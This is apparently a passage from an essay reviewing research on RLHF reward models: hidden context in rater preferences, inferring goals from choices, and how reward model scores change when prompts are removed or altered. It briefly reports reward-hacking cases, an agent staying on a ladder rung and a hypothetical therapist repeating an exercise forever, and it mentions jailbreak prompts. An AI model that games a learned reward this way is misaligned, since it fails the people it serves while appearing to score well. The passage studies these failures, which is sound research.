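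Ratings achieve this by requiring more of the rater. He can say that P is better than Q by judging two answers to one question, but to give P a 1 he needs some idea of what a 4 would be, and he has to apply that idea to directions and bus timetables alike. A comparison requires him to judge whether one thing is a better K than another, which Geach thought we could always make sense of. A believer in plain goodness could reply that the directions really are better than the invented bus, and that pairwise data fail to record it. The algebra doesn't refute him, but it means nobody can infer plain goodness from a score that came from comparisons within prompts.

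Removing the prompts would put all four replies on one scale, because the comparisons would leave only one amount undetermined. But raters would have to compare directions with bus advice without knowing what anyone had asked.

### Raters who judge by different standards

A reply's score can also hide a disagreement about what makes replies good. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects raters' choices but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. This includes who the rater is, which instruction he was following, and whatever made him lapse. If a developer pooled the two groups of Enduro raters from the previous section, the clip of overtaking would be chosen 90 times under one instruction and 10 times under the other, for a total of 100 out of 200. The model would therefore score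 the two clips equally, although nearly every rater had a definite view.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that the fitted scores rank the alternatives in the same order as the *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each candidate by how often it beats the others on average. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, a model that can give any score to any alternative, and a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees exactly one best fit.

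To see how this works, take three new replies to the question about the post office. A is a single sentence, B lists every turning with a landmark, and C is the longest but leaves out a turning. Sixty per cent of the raters judge for brevity and rank them A, B, C. The other forty per cent judge for thoroughness and rank them B, C, A. The reward model doesn't know which standard a rater was using, so it receives only these proportions:

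| | Share of wins against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | | 0.4 |

B gets the highest score, although most raters put A first. Training adjusts each reply's score until its predicted total of wins matches its actual total, apart from the effect of the small penalty. A higher score always means a higher predicted total, so the scores follow the order of the actual totals. Without the penalty, the best fit gives C a score of 0, A about 1.24 and B about 1.55. With only one score per reply, the model can't reproduce all three proportions, and it predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, when in fact A beats B 60% of the time.

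B may deserve to win, since everybody ranks it first or second, but nobody decided that this was the right way to weigh brevity against thoroughness. The result also depends on C. If the raters had never seen C, A would have won with 60% of the choices, even though A and B would have been the same.

The raters could also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If those who care about brevity pretended to like B least and ranked the replies A, C, B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who understand this have an incentive to lie.

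Comparisons also don't record how much better one option is than the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college and could mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose the information is worth 50 points to the 20% of users who need it and bores the others, who each lose 1 point. On average, mentioning the grant is worth $0.2 \times 50 - 0.8 \times 1 = 9.2$ points, but 80% of users prefer a reply that leaves it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank replies by their average value from comparisons alone, however many it has. Fitting a model to numerical ratings would recover the averages, provided that one user's 50 means the same as another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

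Hidden context is less damaging when it only adds random noise of the same kind to every reply, because the scores then generally follow the order of the averages. They can depart from that order when the context favours some replies over others, as a difference in standards does.

Anthropic's separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness are a real example. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset and on both together, then tested them on *jailbreak* prompts, which people write to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 52.4% of cases, the combined model in 25.1% and the harmlessness model in 3.7%. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers to ordinary questions.

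They also trained models that return a range of possible scores for each reply rather than a single score. The range is wide when raters' choices conflict in a way that the text of the reply doesn't explain. By one measure, the text accounted for 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. So the ranges can show that something is missing, even if nobody labelled the data by standard. They don't show what the missing standard is, or whether helpfulness or harmlessness should prevail. Judging each reply by the low end of its range reduced the preference for harmful answers to 13.4%, but it was the researchers who chose to be cautious.

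### Did they want it for itself?

Even when a single rater applies a single standard, we may not know what his choice was for. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a hypothetical assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may have chosen them because she likes the taste, in which case the assistant should cook vegetables more often. Or she may dislike the taste and be thinking of her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream.

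They show how much this can matter with a small example of three situations, which we can picture as those of a delivery van. Waiting at the depot earns 0. At each step there is a small chance, say 1%, that a parcel arrives and the van sets off with it. Each step of driving with the parcel earns −1, and delivering it earns a large reward, say 100, after which the van returns to the depot. The van can also keep driving and never deliver.

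A van that always delivers spends about 100 of every 102 steps at the depot, one driving and one delivering, so it earns $(100 - 1)/102$, or about 0.97 per step. A van that drives forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Now suppose that raters compare clips one step long. They like to see the van on the road with a parcel, because a delivery usually follows. The standard method assumes that they judge each clip by the sum of the rewards inside it. Marklund and colleagues prove that if raters instead judge each clip by what they expect to follow it, the method learns those expectations as rewards. With these numbers and the depot at 0, the learned reward is about 97 for driving with the parcel and 99 for delivering it. The van that never delivers now earns 97 per step, compared with less than 2 for the van that delivers.

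The mistake doesn't have to be that large. If the reward is correct for waiting and delivering but gives 5 for driving with the parcel, then driving around forever earns 5 per step, while delivering earns only about 1.03. Something similar happened in an earlier experiment on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward gave credit for reaching the top rung, and the trained agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists first ask a patient to resist washing his hands for a minute, then for longer. A system that had learned to value the one-minute exercise might repeat it forever, particularly since a patient who recovers stops coming.

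The proof assumes that raters judge very short clips only by what will follow, and that they predict this correctly. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of rewards and expectations. Marklund and colleagues also think their formal definition of the mistake is probably too strict for real cases. The van's behaviour requires a halfway stage where the system can stay and keep collecting rewards, and a single reply to a question offers less opportunity for that than a long course of therapy.

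Still, this is the gap in the data that most clearly concerns purpose. The raters knew that the van was on the road to deliver something. If the developer had recorded that, she could have rewarded only the delivery. Instead, she recorded which of two clips they preferred.

### Goals and mistakes

We infer what people want from what they choose by assuming that they choose reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we could infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and errors. We see only the behaviour, and any reward could produce it if paired with a suitable planner.

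A rater who keeps choosing replies that give visitors the direct route to the post office might want them to arrive quickly and be choosing correctly. He might instead want them to be late and mistakenly choose the reply that gets them there sooner every time. Or he might want nothing in particular and choose short routes out of habit. These explanations predict the same choices in every case, including cases he hasn't seen yet, so watching him for longer wouldn't show which is right.

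The same ambiguity appears in the training formula if we write it with a *rationality parameter*, $\beta$, which measures how reliably the rater chooses the reply he values more:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (r_A - r_B)}}$$

A probability of 0.73 results from $\beta = 1$ and a score difference of 1 in A's favour, but also from $\beta = 0.5$ and a difference of 2, or from $\beta = -1$ and a difference of 1 in *B's* favour. Developers usually fix $\beta$ at a single positive value for all comparisons. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering $\beta$ where cognitive biases are likely to distort a rater's judgement, so that those choices count for less. That seems sensible, but somebody has to decide which judgements are distorted, and they can't tell from the choices alone.

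Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't work out what a person wants by choosing the simplest explanation of her behaviour, which is how scientists usually choose between explanations that fit the same data. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that pairs a reward with a planner must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone. But adding hardly any code to that description produces an absurd explanation, such as "she wants nothing and just does this" or "she wants to do exactly what she does". The absurd explanations are therefore among the shortest.

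A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to say where people go wrong and by how much. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for products, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To say what those people wanted, we would need to know the size of the error for each product. We can also take any sensible explanation, reverse both what the person wants and how she pursues it, and get an opposite explanation of almost the same length.

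Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge one weakness in the argument, which is that a program's length depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, so they have to assume a "reasonable" language, and nobody has a settled account of what makes one reasonable. Their claim that sensible explanations are longer is also a conjecture. But the point about reversal is hard to avoid, since reversing twice takes very little code in any ordinary language.

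Nobody believes that raters want visitors to be late. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence for what they call *normative assumptions*, since people agree so readily about what others want that they must share assumptions they didn't get from observation. This is good support for the implicit-background claim, but the assumption needed here is about the person who chooses. It may be as simple as "people mostly choose what they prefer", which includes nothing about what directions are for. So the result lends little support to the purpose claim, and it shows that a background can be necessary without being anything like an account of a purpose.

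Research on how people make choices over time has reached similar conclusions without supposing that anyone is perverse. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that people's choices alone aren't enough to determine all three of what they value, what they believe about the consequences, and how much they care about the future. Even if researchers know the last two, different sets of values would still fit the same choices, so they have to add a restriction on the values for each situation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning to choose well. Without a further assumption about how these people choose, an observer can in general find out only which action they like best in each situation, not how they rank the others.

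### What the rater thought he saw

Raters can also make sensible choices based on a false belief. In an early experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Some raters approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the video's angle it seemed to be holding it, so the training rewarded the wrong behaviour.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest treating the approval as a judgement of what the rater believed had happened. If we know that he thought the hand was holding the ball, we can infer from his approval that he values grasping. They represent a behaviour by how strongly it has certain features, and assume that a rater evaluates it by adding up the value of each feature he believes to be present.

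The case of the post office that moved last year shows how this could work. Suppose a rater cares about two features of directions, accuracy and a confident tone, and gives 3 points to a confident reply that he believes is accurate. We can't tell from this score how many points he gives for each feature. He then gives 1 point to another confident reply, which he knows is wrong. If his score is the sum of the points for each feature, a confident tone is worth 1 point to him and accuracy is worth 2. The first reply would have sent the visitor to an empty building, so by his own standard it deserved only 1 point.

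In general, the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about what he has seen vary enough to distinguish every combination of features that could occur. But to do the calculation, we have to know which features the rater cares about, which of them each behaviour has, and which he believes it has. Lang and Forré admit that nobody has an explicit list of these features. They tentatively propose using a large AI model's internal representations instead, which would only have to be rich enough to express those features.

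If that worked, the developer wouldn't have to state or even know the rater's standard, but she would still be relying on the AI model's way of dividing the world into categories.

### Can earlier training or better data fill the gaps?

The language model inside a reward model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, much of which makes clear why people ask for directions. This earlier training, called *pretraining*, is probably why a reward model seldom learns anything as strange as a preference for late arrivals. The question is whether pretraining only helps the model use what the comparisons already contain or adds something that they don't.

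Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this by keeping the comparisons the same and changing the underlying language model. They had reward models score every word or piece of a word in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had looked at two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues found the same tendency across ten leading reward models. Those based on Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and those based on Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships. The language models already showed this difference before they were trained on preferences.

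More comparisons reduced the difference but didn't always remove it. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the Llama and Gemma versions needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to become similar. Versions built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after that many. The main tests used one-word answers, so the results may be weak evidence of how the models judge long replies. But *RewardBench 2* (2025) also reports that reward models slightly favour text written by the language model they were built from, whatever their training data.

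Here the researchers changed the background and the verdict on the same answers changed, as the implicit-background claim predicts. But that background is a general leaning towards certain values, not an account of what an answer to that question is for. Where pretraining gives a model a good grasp of purpose, as it may with directions, this is because people wrote about their purposes in the training text.

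The other obvious remedy is more varied data, which can help with Alice. If the assistant offers her a choice between vegetables and an equally healthy ice cream, her choice should show whether she was eating vegetables for her health. But some gaps remain however much the cases vary. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers people who repeatedly choose between options with uncertain payoffs, such as slot machines. Suppose one player mistakes 30% of his losses for wins. A machine that pays out half the time then seems to him to pay out 65% of the time. He will behave exactly like a player who sees everything correctly but has machines that pay out more often. An observer who sees only which machines they play can only guess which player is which.

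Biechy and colleagues show that the observer can do better by interfering. If she secretly makes one machine lose many times in a row, a clear-sighted player will give up on it. A player with *confirmation bias*, who discounts losses more heavily the more he trusts a machine, will probably keep playing it. But the test doesn't help her detect a player who overlooks some of his wins and registers every loss accurately, because he sees a run of losses just as a clear-sighted player does.

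The observer has to suspect a particular bias before she can design a test for it, just as the assistant has to think of health before it can offer Alice the healthy ice cream. A large and varied enough collection of choices might include the right test by accident, but the reward model could learn from it only if its input indicated which ice cream was healthy. Otherwise, Alice's concern for her health would be another piece of hidden context.

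## What happens when a reward model is not told the task?

The prompt is usually the most important context a reward model receives, and the easiest to remove. A researcher can delete the prompt, or replace it with a different one, and see whether the same reply gets a different score. This is fairly close to having a reward model judge unconstrained behaviour, but not quite the same, because a person or a language model wrote each reply to answer some prompt, and the reply may still show what that prompt was.

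### Mathematics with the question deleted

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models that grade worked solutions to mathematics problems. The models learned from solutions labelled correct or incorrect, not from raters' preferences, so their scores estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Two were Skywork-o1 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The other two were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, one trained to grade whole solutions and the other to grade each step.

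The researchers used the smallest Skywork model to score 32 solutions to each problem, then measured how much each score changed when they removed part of the input. The problems came from four collections, ranging from school word problems to olympiad questions. Deleting the question generally changed the scores least. Deleting half of the solution changed them more, and deleting everything except the question and the final answer changed them most.

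To see whether these changes affected decisions, Xu and colleagues had language models write several solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was correct, averaged over four collections:

| Solutions and scorer | One solution, no selection | Normal input | Question deleted | Wrong question attached | Second half of solution deleted |
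|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 from Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Best of 8 from Llama 3.2 1B, Llama whole-solution scorer | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.6 |
| Best of 8 from Llama 3.2 1B, Llama step-by-step scorer | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 29.7 |

The Qwen result can't show much, because choosing among 16 solutions gained only about two points in the first place. The Llama results are more informative. Selection added 10.4 and 8.2 points when the reward model was given the question, and 7.4 and 6.3 points when it wasn't, so roughly a quarter of the benefit disappeared. Xu and colleagues call the loss minor, which seems a little generous, though most of the benefit remained.

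### Did the scores ignore the question?

One explanation is that the scores hardly depend on what a solution is for. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly measure whether a solution is coherent, and that people have overestimated the role of understanding the problem. But their results show that the question has some effect. Attaching the wrong question to the Llama solutions wiped out the whole benefit of selection. Changing the numbers in a question also moved the scores more than deleting the question did, especially on school word problems.

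A better explanation is that a worked solution usually reveals the question. Suppose a solution reads, "Five bags of 12 apples make 60, and she gives away 8, so she has 52 left." Anyone can tell that the question was how many apples she has left, and can check the arithmetic. The solutions in the experiment also came from language models that had seen the question, so most presumably attempted the right problem. A scorer needs the question mainly to catch solutions that answer a different one. If the question was how many *full bags* she has left, the answer is 4, but nothing in the working shows that 52 is wrong.

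The kind of behaviour is also still recognisable after the question is deleted. A page of equations that ends with a boxed number is clearly a solution to a mathematics problem, and solutions have a standard, just as directions do. In Geach's terms, the scorer still has the noun, even without the details. So the experiment shows that a behaviour's purpose need not be stated when the behaviour makes it plain. It does not show that a scorer can judge behaviour whose purpose is neither stated nor evident.

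### Recovering the prompt from the reply

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, measure how clearly a reply reveals its prompt. A language model represents a text as a long list of numbers called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The researchers trained a *prompt decoder*, a program that predicts the prompt's embedding from a representation of the reply. Its error is the squared distance between the predicted and real embeddings, so a small error means the reply makes clear what it is answering.

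The researchers trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four replies each. Replies to the same prompt may differ in length or flattery, but they all respond to the same request, so training favours the features they share. To test the decoder, they took 300 replies that had won a comparison and had another language model rewrite them in a different style while keeping the facts. The decoder's error was smaller for the original than for the rewrite in 87.7% of cases, but it was smaller for the winning reply than for the losing one only about half the time.

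The second comparison separates recognising a purpose from judging how well a reply serves it. Both sets of directions make it obvious that somebody asked the way to the post office, so a program that only infers the question has no basis for choosing between them. If a reward model ranks replies the same way without the prompt, it may have inferred the purpose from the replies, but it must also have learned what counts as serving that purpose well.

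Refusals are an exception to the idea that a good reply reveals its prompt. If somebody asks how to make a poison, the reply "I can't help with that" gives almost no clue to the request, while a full recipe reveals it completely. Lu and colleagues noticed this problem in safety data.

They use the decoder's error to adjust the training of reward models. If $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected replies, and $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the decoder's errors for them, the penalty for each pair becomes

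$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(r_c - r_r) + k(s_c - s_r)]}}$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the adjustment. When the chosen reply reveals the prompt better, $s_c - s_r$ is negative, so training has to put a larger gap between the two scores to reach the same penalty. The fitted score is then the score from ordinary training minus $k$ times the decoder's error. The researchers switch the adjustment off for pairs in which the chosen reply looks much less relevant than the rejected one, as a refusal often does.

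This raised the accuracy of a reward model built on the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 from 83.22% to 86.83% on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. The improvement suggests that ordinary training had made the scores depend too little on the prompt.

### Ordinary requests under one fixed instruction

Mathematics may be an unusually easy case, because so much of a solution can be checked without the question. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a similar test on ordinary requests to an assistant. They used 378 prompts from the HelpSteer collection, each with four replies that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models scored every reply twice, once with the original prompt and once with the prompt replaced by a fixed instruction such as "Please respond."

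For each prompt, they averaged the scores of its four replies and compared this with the average human rating. With the original prompts, the correlation between the two averages was between 0.40 and 0.58, depending on the model. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.) Under the fixed instruction, it fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The models still scored the replies to some prompts higher than others, but the differences had little to do with how helpful people had found those replies.

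This result concerns prompt averages, not the ranking of replies to the same prompt. A model's scores could stop reflecting whether the answers about tax were better on average than the answers about cooking, yet still rank the best answer about tax first. A separate analysis in the same paper suggests that the rankings got worse too. Among replies to the same prompt, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a score 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations higher when the models had the real prompt. Under the fixed instruction, the figure ranged from −0.19 to 0.21 and was clearly negative for two of the six models. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, the relationship weakened but stayed positive for all six.

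Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that the fixed instruction may be an unfamiliar kind of input. Reward models learn from prompts and replies that belong together, and few of their training examples can have paired "Please respond." with a detailed explanation of inheritance tax. The poor scores might therefore be due as much to the unfamiliar input as to the missing purpose. A human rater could ask what the reply was for, but a reward model gives a score whether or not the input includes that information.

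Still, the contrast with mathematics makes sense. Without the question, a reader can't tell whether "Yes, but only after six" is a perfect answer or a useless one. A summary can look excellent until someone compares it with the original article. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a missing prompt matters more when the task is harder to infer from the reply.

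Reward model scores also depend on the history of a conversation. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 163 conversations with more than one turn and rescored the last reply with only the user's final message as context. The score changed by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations, depending on which of seventeen models they used. MacIntyre thought we need this kind of history to identify an action, but the change doesn't show that scores based on the full conversation were more accurate.

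### How a ranking can survive the wrong prompt

*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training gives a reward model too little reason to use the prompt. Each pair of replies in a typical dataset appears with only one prompt, so a model can fit the raters' choices by learning which reply wins, without learning how that depends on the prompt. When the researchers replaced the prompts in two of a publicly available reward model's training datasets with random ones, the gaps between the model's scores for the two replies stayed centred around their original values.

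This seems to conflict with Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's finding that a wrong prompt greatly lowers scores. On HelpSteer2, random wrong prompts lowered a reply's score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the model. In 88% to 99% of cases, a reply scored higher with its own prompt than with any of four random ones.

The two findings are compatible because a wrong prompt can lower both scores by the same amount. Suppose replies A and B score 2 and 1 as answers to the visitor who wants the post office. If we attach them to the question about the airport bus, they might score −1 and −2. Each score has fallen by 3, which shows that the model depends heavily on the prompt, but the gap between them is still 1. (Training on comparisons within a prompt wouldn't require this drop.)

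It isn't obvious that the gap *should* change here. Both replies are useless to somebody looking for the airport bus, and a rater who had to choose might still pick the shorter one. A more revealing prompt would be "Describe a pleasant walk to the post office", which ought to reverse the preference for A. Random prompts are probably much more like the airport question, so a stable gap is less alarming than it looks. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried substitute prompts that asked only a sub-question of the original. With these, the average drop for five of six models was 1.0 to 1.3 standard deviations, compared with 3.3 to 3.8 for random prompts. So the models react far more strongly to a change of subject than to a change in the question asked about it.

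### Splitting the score in two

Mao and colleagues propose a way to measure how much of a preference depends on the prompt. They write the score of reply $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{related}}(x, y) + r_{\text{free}}(y)$$

The *prompt-free* part stays the same whatever the prompt is, and the *prompt-related* part is the rest. Many different splits would satisfy this equation, so they add a condition. Once we subtract the prompt-free gap between two replies, the model should have no preference between them on average across prompts. If $\Delta(x)$ is the gap between the scores of A and B under prompt $x$, the prompt-free gap is the number $g$ for which

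$$\text{average over } x \text{ of } \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta(x) - g)}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Suppose A beats B by 3 when the visitor wants the quickest route and loses by 1 when she wants a pleasant walk. If the two prompts are equally likely, $g$ is 1, which is the model's general preference for A. Subtracting $g$ leaves a prompt-related gap of 2 in A's favour for the quick route and 2 in B's favour for the walk. The corresponding probabilities of preferring A are about 0.88 and 0.12, which average to 0.5.

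The average gives more weight to prompts that are more likely to have produced the two replies, so a large prompt-free gap can mean either that the model neglects the prompt or that the replies only make sense with one kind of prompt. Suppose that only a request for the quickest route could have led to these replies. The average then includes just that prompt, $g$ is 3, and the whole preference counts as prompt-free, even if the model has learned that visitors want to arrive soon.

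Mao and colleagues regard a large prompt-free gap as a sign of bias, such as a bias towards long replies. Their training method focuses on pairs where this gap is small or favours the wrong reply, and uses the other pairs later. They report that the resulting reward models outperform strong alternatives, so reducing such biases seems to help overall.

But a developer would want to keep some prompt-free preferences. Under almost any prompt, a reward model may prefer replies that don't insult people or reveal somebody's password. These standards concern what the assistant owes people, not what a particular reply is for. If a reward model has learned such duties, many of them should appear in the prompt-free part of the score, alongside habits that nobody would defend.

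### Where does a default standard come from?

Some of those habits show up when a prompt gives a reward model almost no context. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) put the "greatest thing ever" question from the previous section to ten publicly available reward models. Since "thing" is one of Geach's empty nouns, this is about as close as a prompt can come to asking what is plain good. They scored every entry in each model's vocabulary, including emoji, fragments of code and blank space. Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 entries, and those built on Gemma have about 256,000.

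The smallest model gave its highest score, 4.56, to "LOVE" in capitals, followed by "felicity". Slurs and words for violent crimes were near the bottom, as one might expect, but "pathologist" scored −9.25, almost the same as "killers" at −9.31. It is hard to think of a sensible standard that would rate the two so similarly. Perhaps the model had learned to associate "pathologist" with death from its training text.

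Christian and colleagues found striking differences between the models' rankings, even for models from the same developer, which suggests that the models had not all learned one default standard of goodness. Their scores partly matched human rankings from a website where volunteers compare people, things and ideas from Wikipedia. The volunteers' willingness to make such comparisons is a small point against Geach, although each volunteer may have supplied their own standard.

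Parts of the default seem to come from how developers made the models. The scores favoured common words more than the human rankings did, although a word's frequency has nothing to do with how great the thing is. The scores also tended to be low for words for certain groups of people, such as "Jews" and "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of training models to be harmless. Replies that mention these groups may often have lost comparisons because they were abusive, and a model could then have learned to mark down the words themselves. If so, a rule that made sense for judging abusive replies has survived in a setting where its purpose no longer applies, which is rather like what MacIntyre thinks happened to modern morality.

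The underlying language model also shapes the default standard, as the comparison of Llama and Gemma in the previous section showed. The standard can therefore combine values from ordinary writing, the purposes of past raters and accidents of word frequency. Only some of this mixture concerns what anything is for, so the mixture supports the implicit-background claim much more than the purpose claim.

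These models still assigned value in the weakest sense when the task was deleted, since they gave a number even to blank space. Deleting the task did affect how well their scores predicted human ratings, which is what most of these experiments test. Only the mathematics experiment also tests whether the chosen answers were right, because its problems have known solutions. None of the experiments settles whether the models judge each kind of reply, such as directions or a summary, by the right standard for that kind. The drop under a wrong prompt suggests that relevance is part of what the score measures, but a model could respond to relevance without applying the right standard. To test that, a researcher would have to change only the standard and keep the request and reply the same.

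## Does telling the model the purpose change its judgement?

A researcher can also keep a request and two replies the same and change only the purpose of the request. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. In one case, the request is for a five-paragraph essay about why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply discusses vitamin C and the topping's invention in Canada in the 1960s, while the other discusses sales and supply chains. The request alone gives no reason to prefer either, but the first is better if a student needs the essay for a nutrition class, and the second is better if the student is entering a business studies competition.

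Pitis and colleagues call such cases *reasonable preference reversals*, and their dataset contains more than 20,000 examples. Each pair of replies comes with two contexts, one favouring each reply, so a judge that doesn't see the context can't do better than chance. Some contexts are *scenarios*, which describe the situation behind the request, as with the two students. Others are *criteria*, which only name a feature to judge by, such as whether the essay considers pineapple's economic impact on the food industry.

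The idea comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it is meant to apply in all conceivable circumstances. Pitis and colleagues think many, perhaps most, of the comparisons raters make are not basic. The implicit-background claim is similar but covers all judgements of value.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which each judge chose the reply that the context favoured. Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo are general language models that the researchers asked to score replies, and UltraRM is an ordinary reward model. The researchers trained the context-aware reward model themselves, partly on other examples from the same dataset.

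| Judge | No context | With a scenario | With a criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51.8 | 63.4 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 74.8 | 90.1 |
| UltraRM | 52.3 | 77.3 | 87.6 |
| Context-aware reward model | 51.1 | 96.2 | 98.5 |
| People (100 cases) | – | 95 | 97 |

So telling a model the context does change its judgement, usually in the right direction. But the untrained models did noticeably better with a criterion than with a scenario. Given a scenario, the judge still has to infer which features would serve the essay's purpose. A criterion removes this step and needn't mention a purpose. The test was also fairly easy, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases to be clear-cut. The nutrition scenario even includes the student's wish for historical context.

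### Finding the right context

Pitis and colleagues recommend splitting the judgement into two steps, which they call *context-aware preference modelling*. The system first settles on a context and then compares the replies within it. This separates two ways of going wrong. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in value between two replies in the real context $c$. Let $\hat{\Delta}_c$ be the model's estimate if it knows the context, and $\hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}$ its estimate if it guesses the context to be $\hat{c}$. Then

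$$|\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}| \le |\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_c| + |\hat{\Delta}_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}|$$

Suppose the visitor wants a pleasant walk to the post office, which makes the river route 2 points better than the direct one. A model told this puts the river route ahead by 1.5 points. A model that scores the routes as if she were in a hurry puts the direct route ahead by 3, an error of 5 points. Of that error, 0.5 points come from misjudging the replies and 4.5 from misjudging what she wanted.

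Asking people for contexts may therefore be more useful than asking them for more comparisons. But Pitis and colleagues point out that a context could specify which reply is better. The comparison would then be trivial, and all the difficulty would lie in finding the context. So how much a model gains from a statement of purpose depends partly on how much of the verdict the statement already contains.

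A context also doesn't have to be stated by anyone. Pitis and colleagues invented five users and had GPT-4 Turbo choose replies on their behalf. Their context-aware model matched 52.8% of these choices without a user profile and 80.3% with one. It still matched 76.2% when GPT-4 Turbo wrote the profile from 32 of a user's choices. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) gives the reward model examples of earlier choices in its input instead of a written profile. When the researchers reversed the choices in the examples, the model reversed its own verdicts more often as the number of examples grew. The verdicts followed a standard that nobody had put into words, which again counts against the prior-account claim as it applies to predicting choices.

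### When the model ignores what it is told

Pitis and colleagues also told judge models that the user wanted bad examples, so poor replies should get higher ratings. A small version of Llama 3 still matched the ordinary verdict in 86.5% of cases on one dataset, compared with 88.3% without the instruction. GPT-4 Turbo matched it in only 30.9%, so it mostly reversed its verdicts. These models are from 2024 or earlier, and the instruction is strange, but the Llama result shows that a model can be given a standard and still judge almost as it did without it.

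*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran a more realistic test. It used 288 user profiles, each combining one of 18 sets of values, taken from answers to the World Values Survey, with one of 16 sets of style preferences, such as warm or cold and brief or detailed. Given a question such as "Do you consider family important?" and two replies, the models had to predict which reply a user would prefer. They did this under five conditions: with no profile, with only the user's values, with only the user's style preferences, with both and an instruction to put values first, and with both and an instruction to put style first.

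Adding values or style alone raised accuracy by about 12 points on average across six models. The best model went from 42% without a profile to about 75% with a full one. When the researchers supplied only the preferences relevant to the pair (the "oracle" setting), accuracy was over 99%. That figure is high partly because they had kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly in that setting. Still, it shows that the replies contained the necessary clues. A full profile includes around 200 statements about values, so the gap of about 25 points between the full-profile and oracle settings is probably due largely to the difficulty of finding the relevant ones.

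When a user's values favoured one reply and their style preferences favoured the other, the models mostly followed style unless the researchers told them what to prioritise. This held even when the profile contained only four statements of each kind. The benchmark counts the reply that matches the user's values as correct in these cases. Putting values first is reasonable, but the designers chose that priority and it isn't in the profile.

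A profile of this kind also doesn't state what the reply is for. A religious user who asks whether family matters may want a reply that shares his outlook, or he may be preparing for a debate and want to hear the other side. His values are the same in both cases. *EVALUESTEER* is therefore more relevant to the implicit-background claim than to the purpose claim.

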